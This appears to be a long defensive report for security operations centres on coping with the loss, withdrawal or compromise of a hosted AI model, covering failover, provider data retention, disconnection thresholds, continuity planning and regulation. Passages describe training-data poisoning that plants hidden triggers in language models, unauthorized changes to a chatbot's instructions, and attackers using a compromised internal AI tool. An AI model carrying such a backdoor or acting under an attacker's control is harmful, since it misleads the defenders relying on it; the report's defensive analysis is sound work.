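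The standard remedy is to make each request wait longer after every failure and to add a small random delay so that requests don't all retry at once. In the final version of the test, requests waited one to two seconds after the first failure, two to three after the second, and four to five after the third, up to a maximum of 30. This prevents a retry storm but doesn't add capacity, so at 15 requests a minute, 100 requests still take almost seven minutes.

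A SOC should therefore arrange a limit on its second account high enough to cover its busiest emergency hour. It should also decide which work goes first, so that questions about a live intrusion don't wait behind routine alerts. Even a generous limit may not help if thousands of other customers switch to the same provider at once. Paying for reserved capacity offers some protection.

**Switching back.** Returning to the main model too early can cause a second interruption. On July 23, OpenAI's services began to recover after about three and a half hours, but then the network supplier's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks began dropping traffic, and the disruption continued for another three hours. Two days later, engineers fixed a faulty configuration, but an automated system reinstalled the faulty version about an hour and a half later. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI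 hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), that was the company's fourth incident in four days. If the second model is working well, a team has little reason to move back in the middle of an investigation. It can send routine alerts to the recovered service first.

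## What should defenders do if the provider or its model is compromised?

A gateway won't switch away from a compromised model that keeps answering and passes its health checks. A person has to decide to stop trusting it, often with poor information. Anthropic announced the June withdrawal the same evening, but customers may not hear about a break-in for weeks.

### What attackers can compromise

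Attackers may steal customers' data or keys from a provider or one of its suppliers. In November 2025, OpenAI reported that someone had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company it used on its developer site, and taken the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. The thief got no prompts or keys, and the models worked normally. Customers had little to fix, though they could expect more convincing phishing emails.

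Stolen text can do serious damage if it contains passwords or access tokens. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens from Drift, an AI chat product, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies, including Cloudflare. Cloudflare searched its stolen support tickets for secrets, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. It told customers to treat any log, token or password they had shared in a ticket as compromised. If a model provider's stored data leaks, a SOC should treat anything it has pasted into the hosted model as compromised too.

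A break-in is more dangerous at a library or gateway between the team and the model, because that software handles every request and answer. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, with malicious code that collected passwords and keys from machines that installed them. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to a security scanner in their build process. A SOC that uses a gateway for failover often stores every provider's key in it, so one bad update can expose both its main and fallback accounts.

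Someone may also alter the model's behavior. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's standing instructions without authorization. Users noticed quickly because the replies were odd. A change that made the model call one intruder's program harmless would have been much harder to notice. There seems to be no public report of an outsider altering the weights of a leading hosted model, so that risk is still mostly theoretical.

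Finally, attackers can take over a defender's own AI tool without compromising the provider. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.3 billion on October 29, 2026, after attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. On October 20, they used one of those computers and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques.

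Binance has not explained how the attackers used the AI tool, according to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, which follows the company's incident report closely. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. That fits the published facts, since the theft itself relied on stolen credentials and Binance's wallet-signing service. The case still matters to a SOC because an intruder who controls its AI agent gets all of the agent's access, which may include searching every log, reading email and isolating machines.

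### What the provider holds during an incident

During an investigation, a SOC may send its provider the intruder's commands, the names of internal machines, passwords from the logs that still work, and the team's theories about where the intruder is. An intruder who obtained that material would learn which footholds the team had missed.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had negotiated.

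By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. If an automated system flags it, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. But such a system is likely to flag an intruder's commands. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even when the customer has a zero-retention agreement. A SOC should therefore assume that Anthropic may keep its incident data for much longer than 30 days.

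The storage period also depends on how the team sends its material:

| Use of Claude | How long Anthropic normally keeps the content |
|---|---|
| An ordinary API request to a model other than Fable or Mythos | Not stored |
| An API request to Fable or Mythos | 30 days |
| A batch of API requests | 29 days |
| Code run in Anthropic's containers | Up to 30 days |
| A file uploaded through the API | Until the customer deletes it or it expires |
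| A session with an agent that Anthropic hosts | Until the customer deletes it |
| A Claude Code session on an employee's computer, if Anthropic's Compliance API captures it | Six years |

Zero-retention agreements do not cover uploaded files, batches or hosted agents, but the API accepts them anyway. A responder who uploads a log as a file, instead of pasting it into a request, can lose the agreement's protection without warning. Personal accounts are another gap, because on consumer plans Anthropic may keep a flagged chat for two years and its safety scores for seven.

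When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company, so the SOC also has to watch for breaches there.

Anthropic is phasing in an alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, in which customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review the data. In the meantime, according to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers some customers zero retention on Fable, though it can withdraw the offer.

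The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default. The article also reports that OpenAI has announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts.

Customer-held storage protects a SOC from a breach at Anthropic, but not from an intruder who is already in the SOC's cloud account. The team should keep the data in a separate account that the SOC's everyday administrators cannot access.

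Letting the provider keep some data may help it detect misuse of stolen credentials. Anthropic says some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that it has difficulty detecting this unless it can monitor traffic. A SOC that chooses zero retention should therefore check its own usage records for requests that nobody on the team made.

Whatever its agreement with the provider, the team should replace known passwords and keys with labels before sending anything. This won't catch secrets hidden in scrambled traffic, like those at Hugging Face, so the team should keep its most sensitive material on its own machines.

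### When to disconnect

A team will rarely have proof of a compromise when it has to decide whether to cut off a provider. In early November 2026, Binance and another exchange, Deribit, removed API keys linked to SignalPlus, a supplier of trading software, after a warning about a possible security problem. Smith (2026) reports in *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning* that nobody had yet confirmed the cause or scope. Binance had reason to be nervous because it had lost billions a week earlier, but acting on a warning still makes sense when someone could do serious damage with a supplier's keys.

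How much evidence a team needs depends on what the model is able to do. Let *p* be the probability that an attacker has compromised the service, *H* the harm from using it for another day if so, and *C* the cost of a day without it. Disconnecting is worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, or:

*p* > *C* / *H*

Suppose a day without the model costs $2,000. If the model runs an agent that can change firewall rules, and a day under an attacker's control would cost $200,000, the team should disconnect it when the chance of compromise reaches 1%. If the model only explains commands to analysts and the harm would be $10,000, the threshold is 20%. No team will know these numbers precisely, but the two thresholds are far enough apart to guide a plan. A tested fallback model reduces *C*, the cost of a day without the main model, so a team that has one can disconnect on weaker evidence.

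Disconnection can also be partial. A team can take away a model's power to act while analysts continue to ask it questions.

| Evidence | First response |
|---|---|
| A credible but unconfirmed warning | Remove the model's power to act, stop sending it sensitive data and call the provider |
| Requests on the team's account that nobody made | Replace the API keys and find out what the thief could read |
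| The provider confirms that someone stole customer data | Replace the keys and every secret the team has sent; keep using the model only if the provider can rule out tampering |
| A poisoned version of the gateway or a library | Disconnect that machine and treat every secret on it as stolen |
| The model clears malware that it used to recognize | Stop relying on its answers and switch to another provider's model |
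| An AI tool does something that nobody asked for | Disable its accounts immediately |

The analyst in charge of the shift should be able to order any of these steps without a manager's approval. A mistaken disconnection slows work for some hours, while waiting for approval could let an attacker use the tool all night. Reconnecting is less urgent and can wait for the head of security. If disconnection is too easy, an attacker could spread a false rumor just before an attack to deprive the SOC of its model, so it makes sense to respond to rumors by limiting the model's powers and to require stronger evidence before disconnecting it completely.

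### Which credentials to revoke

Defenders should first disable the accounts that let an AI agent into their systems, because an intruder can do more harm with those than with the API keys that let their software call the model. They should then replace the API keys, end all open sign-in sessions (which may survive a password change) and replace every secret that appeared in a prompt. They should create the new keys on a clean machine, since an intruder could copy a key made on an infected one.

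The team needs to write down and rehearse these steps in advance. Greig reports that Binance lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access while the theft was under way. The delay was in revoking a wallet authorization, not access to the AI tool. Onchain Diary explains that no single key could cancel the authorization, so staff had to build a procedure. They finished at 00:10 UTC, about four hours after the theft began and 14 minutes after the last unauthorized transfer.

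Binance had already detected malware on one engineer's computer in June, replaced the machine and changed his credentials. In October the attackers got back into his system from a colleague's computer, with the help of the AI tool. A team that replaces one person's credentials should also check which shared tools can reach that person's machine.

### How to recheck earlier conclusions

Disconnecting a compromised model does not correct its earlier conclusions. If the provider can show that thieves only copied data, the team does not need to recheck them. If someone may have altered the model or the gateway, the team should recheck conclusions from the date the provider gives for the break-in or, failing that, from the last time the model passed the team's own tests. Starting from the date of the visible damage is too late, because attackers may have had access well before then. At Binance,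 they had controlled two developers' systems for nine days before they stole anything.

The most urgent decisions to review are those that led people to stop looking at something, such as alerts the model closed, machines it declared clean and exceptions it added to detection rules. A false alarm wastes time, but a person looks at it, while a threat the model dismissed may go unnoticed. Detection rules and patches that the model wrote also need another review because they are still in use.

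Suppose the model closed 10,000 alerts during the suspect period, and analysts recheck a random 300 and find no mistakes. The true error rate is then probably below 1%, which is good evidence against a general fault. But up to 100 alerts could still have been wrongly closed, and an attacker who tampered with the model to hide one intrusion might need only one or two of them.

A better method is to run all 10,000 alerts through another provider's model and have people read the ones on which the two models disagree. If the models disagree on 3%, two analysts spending five minutes on each of those 300 alerts could finish in about a day and a half. They should also read every closed alert about the most important systems, since both models might make the same mistake.

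This is possible only if the SOC has its own record of what it asked, what the model answered, which model version it used and what people did as a result. The provider's copy may be gone, or the attacker may have changed it.

### What customers cannot check

A customer of a hosted model sees only the text that goes in and comes out, and can't examine the weights or confirm that today's model is the one it tested last month. Providers can also miss changes in their own models. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three technical faults had made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. Its tests didn't detect the problem, and its privacy rules made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations that users complained about.

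Deliberate tampering could be harder to find than those accidental faults because the model might behave normally until a prompt contains a particular phrase. In October 2025, Anthropic and two British research institutes reported that 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to create such a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and leading hosted models are probably much larger. But a customer's tests would not reveal such a trigger unless they happened to include the phrase.

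Regular testing is still worthwhile because it can catch cruder changes. A SOC could send the model the same 50 solved cases every day, including some real malware, and investigate if the score drops sharply. It should keep the cases private and add new ones from time to time.

For everything else, customers depend on the provider to tell them, which can be slow. Mixpanel discovered its break-in on November 9, 2025, and gave OpenAI the affected data on November 25. OpenAI told its customers the next day. For Fable and Mythos, Anthropic promises notice of a breach according to each customer's agreement, so the SOC needs to know what its contract requires. Notice clauses often cover only stolen data. A SOC should ask for one that also covers unauthorized changes to the model or its instructions and requires the provider to phone a person on duty.

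### What to require before reconnecting

After a data theft, the provider should state what the thieves took, over what dates, and how it knows they could not change the model. Most teams then need only replace their keys. If attackers tampered with the model, the provider should also explain what they changed and how it restored a clean version, preferably with confirmation from an outside investigator. If a library or gateway was poisoned, the team has to rebuild the affected machine from a version the maintainers have confirmed is clean.

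If an attacker gains control of a SOC's own AI tool, the SOC has to produce this evidence itself. Binance rebuilt or replaced the affected systems and hired a security company to check its findings. A SOC should at least rebuild or replace its affected systems, and it should give the rebuilt tool fewer permissions than it had before.

The model can then return in stages. For the first week, it could read alerts alongside the fallback model, without permission to act, while analysts compare the two models' results. After that, it could propose actions for a person to approve. If the provider will not say when the break-in began or what the attackers could reach, the SOC has no basis for trusting the model again and should stay with its fallback.

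## How does business continuity planning apply to the loss of a model?

A SOC keeps receiving alerts after it stops using its model, whatever the reason. Business continuity planning is the established way to decide in advance how much of an activity must continue during a disruption, who will do it, and how soon normal service must return. Planners developed it for fires, floods and power cuts, and most of it also applies to the loss of a hosted model, except that the customer can't repair the model.

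### The established method

The international standard for business continuity, ISO 22301 (*Security and resilience*, 2019), covers an organization's work as a whole. Its goal is to keep delivering products and services "at an acceptable predefined capacity during a disruption". The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is about recovering a single computer system. A SOC can use ISO 22301 to decide how to keep reading alerts and the NIST guide to plan how to get a working model back.

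In NIST's seven-step process, an organization writes a policy, analyzes the impact of a disruption, takes preventive measures, chooses recovery strategies, writes the plan, tests it with the staff who will use it, and keeps it current. ISO 22301 follows a similar cycle and adds internal audits and regular reviews by senior management.

The impact analysis matters most, because the later steps depend on it. The planner lists the activities that rely on the system and estimates how long each can stop, identifies the people and equipment needed to resume them, and puts them in order of recovery. Four terms describe the result:

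- The maximum tolerable disruption is the longest an activity can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. NIST calls it maximum tolerable downtime.
- The recovery time objective is the time within which the activity is meant to be running again. It normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable disruption, because the team still has a backlog to clear after the system returns.
- The recovery point objective is how much recent data the organization can afford to lose. If it is one hour, someone has to save the data at least every hour.
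- The minimum business continuity objective is the lowest level of service the organization will accept in the meantime, as BSI (2024), the British standards body, explains in its guide to ISO 22301.

Preparing for a faster recovery costs more but reduces the damage from an outage. The total cost is lowest at the recovery time where one more hour of delay would add as much damage as it saves in preparation. NIST suggests drawing the costs of preparation and damage as curves and choosing the point where they cross, which is useful but not quite right because that point may not have the lowest total cost. Few teams can draw either curve accurately, so comparing two or three options is more practical.

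### What to save so that work can move

A substitute model is of little use if the team can't retrieve its instructions and records from the old provider. Prompts and agent instructions are the easiest to protect. The team can keep them as dated text files, with a note of the model each was written for, and save a new copy whenever someone changes them.

Case notes need more care than prompts, because losing three hours of notes during an intrusion could send people back to machines they have already checked, which is worse than losing a month of changes to a prompt. During an investigation, the notes should record what the team knows, which machines it has isolated, what it has ruled out and where the evidence is. A full chat history contains all this, but an analyst or a second model may need a long time to find it. Half a page of notes every hour, kept alongside the full history, is more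 useful.

An AI agent also depends on its tool connections, which let it search logs, look up an account or isolate a machine. The team should record what each tool does, what input it takes, and what the agent is allowed to do with the tool. Passwords and keys belong in a separate, protected store. The team also needs its test sets of solved cases and refusal tests, which it uses to check whether a new model is good enough.

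A team that fine-tunes a hosted model usually can't export the resulting model, so it should keep the training examples. A search index built from one model's embeddings won't work with another's, so the team also needs the original documents to rebuild it.

NIST advises storing backups far enough away that one disaster won't destroy both the originals and the backups. For a SOC, that means keeping one copy outside the provider's systems and another where an intruder in the company network can't reach it. The SOC should also keep phone numbers on paper.

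### A worked example

A hypothetical SOC receives 600 alerts a day. Its hosted model closes 80% of them, or 480, and passes the other 120 to four analysts. Each analyst can read one alert every ten minutes for eight hours, so together they can handle 192 a day. On a normal day, they have room for 72 more.

Without the model, all 600 alerts go to the analysts, and 408 are unread at the end of the day. After three days the backlog is 1,224. If the analysts read alerts in the order they arrive, about 102 of each day's 408 unread alerts will come from the most serious quarter, which few SOCs could accept for even one day.

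If the team reads the most serious quarter of alerts first, it can read all 150 of them and 42 others each day. The remaining 408 go unread, but all of them are lower priority. The ranking must come from the log tool's own rules, because a ranking produced by the model would be lost with it.

The team must eventually review the lower-priority alerts because some intrusions first show up there. At Hugging Face, several tools had picked up signals that the triage system failed to rank as urgent. Suppose the SOC's managers review past incidents and decide that the team must be fully caught up within seven days of losing the model. This deadline is a judgment, and another organization might choose two days or ten.

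When the model returns, it works through the backlog and again closes 80%. The analysts read the rest, using their 72 spare places a day. If the model is gone for *D* days, the time from the loss until the team has caught up is:

*D* + (408 × 0.2 × *D*) / 72 ≈ 2.13*D*

| Model gone for | Unread alerts | Left for people once the model returns | Time to catch up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 34 | 7 | 2.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
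| 1 day | 408 | 82 | 1.1 days | 2.1 days |
| 3 days | 1,224 | 245 | 3.4 days | 6.4 days |
| 4 days | 1,632 | 326 | 4.5 days | 8.5 days |
| 19 days | 7,752 | 1,550 | 21.5 days | 40.5 days |

A three-day loss fits within the seven-day maximum tolerable disruption but a four-day loss does not, so the recovery time objective is three days. A planner who ignored the backlog would have set the objective at seven days and finished clearing the backlog more than a week late.

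A limit measured only in days can also mislead. According to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2025), British regulators observed in October 2025 that the most mature financial firms consider the value and volume of disrupted work as well as its duration. The SOC could set its limit at 1,224 unread alerts. If an attack tripled alerts to 1,800 a day, the team would reach that limit in about 18 hours. Serious alerts, a quarter of the total, would number 450 a day, more than twice what the analysts can read.

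Even on an ordinary day, the team has little spare capacity. With one analyst out sick, it can handle 144 alerts, just below the 150 serious ones. Serious alerts also tend to take longer, and if they average more than 12.8 minutes each, four analysts can't finish them. A live intrusion that occupies two analysts would leave capacity for only 96 alerts. The plan should therefore name people who can help, such as off-duty analysts, network engineers or an outside firm.

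The SOC uses its model for other work too. The times below are examples, but the reasoning behind the order should suit most teams.

| Order | Work the model supports | Maximum tolerable disruption | Recovery time objective | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investigating a live intrusion | 4 hours | 1 hour | Use saved searches and call an outside response firm |
| 2 | Malware analysis | 1 day | 8 hours | Send samples to a specialist |
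| 3 | Lower-priority alerts | 7 days | 3 days | Leave them in the queue |
| 4 | Writing detection rules | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | Keep existing rules and write urgent ones by hand |
| 5 | Checking and fixing software flaws | 30 days | 3 weeks | Fix flaws that attackers are already using |

Alert triage probably accounts for most of the SOC's requests, but it comes third because people can handle the urgent part. If the substitute model has limited capacity, that capacity should go to the investigation first.

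The limit in the last row may be too loose for internet-facing systems. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that UK financial authorities warned in November 2026 that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. A team that relies on a model to write and check patches should review the limit at least once or twice a year.

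### Testing the plan against each kind of loss

A two-hour outage leaves 34 extra alerts, which the model can clear when it returns. Even a two-day outage stays within the three-day objective for the alert queue, so the SOC can usually wait. Responding to a live intrusion has a one-hour objective, and the median OpenAI incident that IsDown recorded this fall lasted 98 minutes, so the SOC needs automatic failover for that work.

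When a model refuses requests, the service is still up, so a continuity plan triggered only by an outage won't start. Analysts can take on 72 extra alerts a day, which is 15% of the 480 the model normally closes. If the model refuses more than that, the team begins to fall behind, so 15% is a sensible trigger for the alert queue. During an investigation the trigger should be much lower, perhaps three failed attempts at the same task. The team needs to move only the affected work off the model.

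The manual plan fails if the model is withdrawn. If the main model were unavailable for 19 days, as Anthropic's was in June, the team would need about six weeks from the start of the outage to catch up. It therefore needs a substitute model. The analysts in this example can read 32% of all alerts, so the substitute must close at least 68% to keep the backlog from growing.

A weaker substitute also has to start sooner. One that closes 75% of alerts leaves analysts able to handle only 42 backlogged alerts a day, so the SOC must have it running after two days instead of three to catch up within seven days. It is hard to predict how long the substitute may have to run, but NIST describes a US federal rule that offers a reasonable benchmark. The rule requires agencies to resume their essential functions within 12 hours and be able to sustain them at another site for up to 30 days.

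If an attacker compromises the model, the SOC has to stop using it and recheck its earlier work. Over a suspect period of three weeks, the model would have closed 10,080 alerts, and analysts with spare capacity for 42 a day would need 240 days to reread them. The table above assumes that the old model clears the backlog when it returns, but using it would be reckless if someone had tampered with it. The substitute therefore has to come from a source the same attacker is unlikely to control.

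On these numbers, manual work alone is enough for most outages and occasional refusals. For anything worse, the SOC needs a second model that it has already tested.

### What financial regulators require

Few laws deal specifically with losing an AI model, but the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to plan for the loss of any important technology supplier. The act has applied since January 2025 and covers banks, insurers, investment firms and others, with lighter duties for very small firms.

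Under DORA, each firm keeps a register of all its contracts for technology services and marks those that support "critical or important functions". It reports new contracts to its regulator at least once a year and hands over the whole register on request. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, says firms and regulators need this overview to see how suppliers are connected and which ones much of the industry depends on.

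For services that support a critical or important function, the firm also needs an exit strategy. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house, without disrupting its business or its clients. It must document the plan, test it and review it periodically. Whether a SOC's model falls under this rule depends on what the model does. A bank would have trouble arguing that the function is unimportant if the model closes most of its security alerts, but it could probably make that argument for a chatbot that tidies up reports.

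DORA sets no single deadline for completing an exit. According to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, the practical test is whether the firm can move the service within the recovery tolerance of the function that depends on it, which is three days for the imaginary SOC. DORA also requires contracts for important services to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service, but no supplier could have honored one on June 12. The firm would have had to rely on the contingency measures that DORA requires alongside the exit plan.

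Before signing such a contract, a firm must also consider concentration risk, including whether it could easily replace the supplier and whether it already has several contracts with the same or closely connected suppliers. In a foreword to DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, Bryan Zhang warns that a diverse set of direct suppliers can conceal reliance on the same models. A bank could list three security vendors in its register and still lose all three tools if they all depend on one model that becomes unavailable. The bank should ask each vendor which model its product uses and record the answer there.

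Outside finance, the EU's NIS2 Directive requires many hospitals, utilities and other essential organizations to plan for business continuity and manage supply-chain risks. Its rules are more general than DORA's, but a hospital could reasonably include its AI providers in both tasks.

### What authorities said about AI providers in 2026

European regulators are considering whether to supervise AI developers directly. In November 2025, they designated 19 technology suppliers as critical under DORA, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in the future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps lead the oversight program, said AI companies had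 shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable.

Designation would let European regulators inspect a provider, investigate its continuity arrangements and recommend changes. If the provider withheld information or blocked an inspection, the regulators could fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for at most six months. This oversight might reduce outages and improve the information customers get, but it would not prevent a US export order, and banks would still be responsible for their own plans.

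Britain has a similar system for "critical third parties" but has been slow to use it. In April 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the system by the end of the year. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the powers were "sitting unused", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). That month, the Bank of England told the committee that a group it runs with industry was studying concentration risk among outside model providers.

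UK financial firms already depend substantially on AI. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Internet Policy Review) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that 86% of these firms use AI. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that the same survey found third-party AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to firms. These figures cover all uses of AI, so the share for security work could be quite different.

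Authorities have paid more attention to AI-driven attacks than to the possibility that defenders will lose access to AI. In May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to be able to recover quickly and to consider AI-enabled defenses that can keep pace with AI-driven attacks. The Bank will also include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 resilience test and is preparing an exercise on simultaneous cyber incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It would be useful to cut off the firms' own AI halfway through the exercise. Firms that follow the May advice will become more dependent on hosted models, and an exercise that leaves those models running won't show whether the firms can manage without them.

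Ofonagoro (2026), in *Banks Are Embracing AI*, reports that US and European banking regulators are examining AI agents and banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions. The closest advice from cybersecurity agencies came in December 2025, when US and Australian agencies and several partners published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies told operators to keep people in charge of the AI and make sure the system can fail safely.

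### How many organizations have a plan

No published survey seems to measure how many organizations have a tested plan for losing a hosted model, but surveys of general continuity planning give a rough upper limit. In the British government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, 53% of small businesses had a continuity plan that covered cybersecurity, up from 44% a year earlier. Few of those plans are likely to have covered the loss of an AI model, so the share of small businesses with a plan for that was probably far lower.

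Security teams are more likely than a typical small business to have thought about this, but Crowley's survey found that many have not built AI into a defined workflow, so they lack the starting point for an impact analysis. If analysts use a model whenever they find it convenient, nobody can say which tasks would stop without it. Asking them to log their requests for two weeks would be an easy way to find out.

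### A tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined emergency while a facilitator reveals new events. It costs little and puts no live system at risk. The version below takes about two hours and should include the shift analysts, the head of security, someone from legal and the person who manages supplier contracts.

| Time | What the facilitator announces | What the team has to decide |
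|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | It is 5:20 p.m. on a Friday. The model returns errors, but the provider's status page shows no problem | Who declares a loss, and on what evidence? |
| 0:15 | The provider emails that a government order has ended access. It gives no return date | Which work moves first, and who switches the alert queue to serious alerts only? |
| 0:30 | One analyst is sick, and a serious alert turns out to be a real intrusion | Who investigates, who keeps reading alerts, and whom does the team call in? |
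| 0:50 | The substitute model answers routine questions but refuses to analyze the intruder's files | After how many attempts does the team stop, and where do the files go next? |
| 1:10 | A security vendor reports that its product relied on the withdrawn model | Which alerts has nobody checked since 5:20? |
| 1:25 | A journalist reports a possible break-in at the substitute's provider. The provider hasn't confirmed it | What can the substitute still do, and what data can it still receive? |
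| 1:45 | The main model returns with stricter filters | Does the team switch back, and what does it test first? |

The participants should not see the events in advance. The facilitator should ask them for proof now and then. If someone says the prompts are in a shared folder, that person should open it. If the plan tells participants to phone a supplier, they should call on a Friday night and see who answers.

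During the exercise, an observer records how long each decision takes and which decisions depend on a single person. Afterward, the team picks the few worst problems, gives each an owner and a deadline, and repeats the relevant parts of the exercise once the problems are fixed. The team should run the full exercise again after changing its main model or losing a key staff member.

The team needs a drill, not just a discussion, to find out whether each analyst can read 48 alerts a day without AI. In the drill, the team works a shift without the model, preferably on a quiet day, while someone outside the drill watches the model's results in case of a real attack. The team can mix in some old alerts whose answers it already knows. The drill then gives two numbers the plan needs, how many alerts people can read by hand and how many real threats they miss. If each analyst can read only 35 alerts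 a day, the imaginary SOC's four analysts can read only 140 between them, and its plan fails on the first day.

### Can people still do the work by hand?

NIST describes manual work as typically acceptable only for short disruptions. With AI, another concern is that people may get worse at a task after a model has been helping them with it.

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centers introduced an AI tool that points out suspicious spots on the screen, then used it in some examinations but not others.

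The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the drop.

A loss of skill within three months is plausible, but a single observational study of 19 doctors can't prove that AI weakened their skills. The study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. The centers performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed.

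The comparison with security work is also loose. Doctors and analysts both search for rare signs of trouble among many normal cases, and both may relax if they expect a machine to catch what they miss. But a doctor using the tool still watches the whole examination, whereas the model in the imaginary SOC closes 480 alerts that no person sees. Analysts might therefore lose their sense of what a harmless alert looks like faster than the doctors lost their ability to spot adenomas. However, the 120 alerts they read are the hard ones, which should keep them in practice at difficult judgments.

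An older study of airline pilots may be closer to security work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), 16 pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though they seldom used them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the plane was or working out the next step without the computer. An analyst's job consists almost entirely of such tasks. The study was small and didn't follow pilots over time, but it suggests that a SOC should worry more about whether analysts can still work out what an intruder is doing than about whether they remember how to operate their tools.

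SOC practitioners told Bromiley and Thurner's team that they feared losing skills, but nobody appears to have measured analysts' skills before and after they began using a model. If analysts' reading speed fell by the same proportion as the doctors' detection rate, about a fifth, the imaginary SOC's capacity would drop from 192 alerts a day to about 152, enough for the serious alerts and two others. There is no reason to expect exactly that loss, but the manual plan could absorb little more slowing than this.

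Analysts can prepare for losing the model by practicing without it. Each analyst could work one shift a month this way, which is about 5% of their time, though less than that is lost because they still read alerts during the shift. On other days, they could write down their own judgment of a few alerts before looking at the model's answer. New staff should learn to search the logs by hand before they get an AI tool that writes the searches. If the team records speed and accuracy in each practice shift, it will know within a few months whether its skills are slipping and can correct the numbers in its plan.

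## Can a model that defenders run themselves take over?

With practice, people can cover the urgent work for a few days. If a hosted model is unavailable for weeks, a SOC needs a fallback model prepared in advance. Once an open-weight model is running on the team's own machines, no provider can withdraw it, retire it or put a new filter in front of it. The best open-weight models are probably good enough for most of what a SOC does, but many teams would struggle to run one.

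### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the general gap between open-weight and proprietary models on December 3, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

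The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

The gap is wider on security tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, it matched hosted models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on an index from the research organization Epoch AI. AISI's newest result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), comes from tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses.

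| Test | Open-weight model | Hosted model it matches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 months |
| General index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 6 months |
| Short security tasks (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

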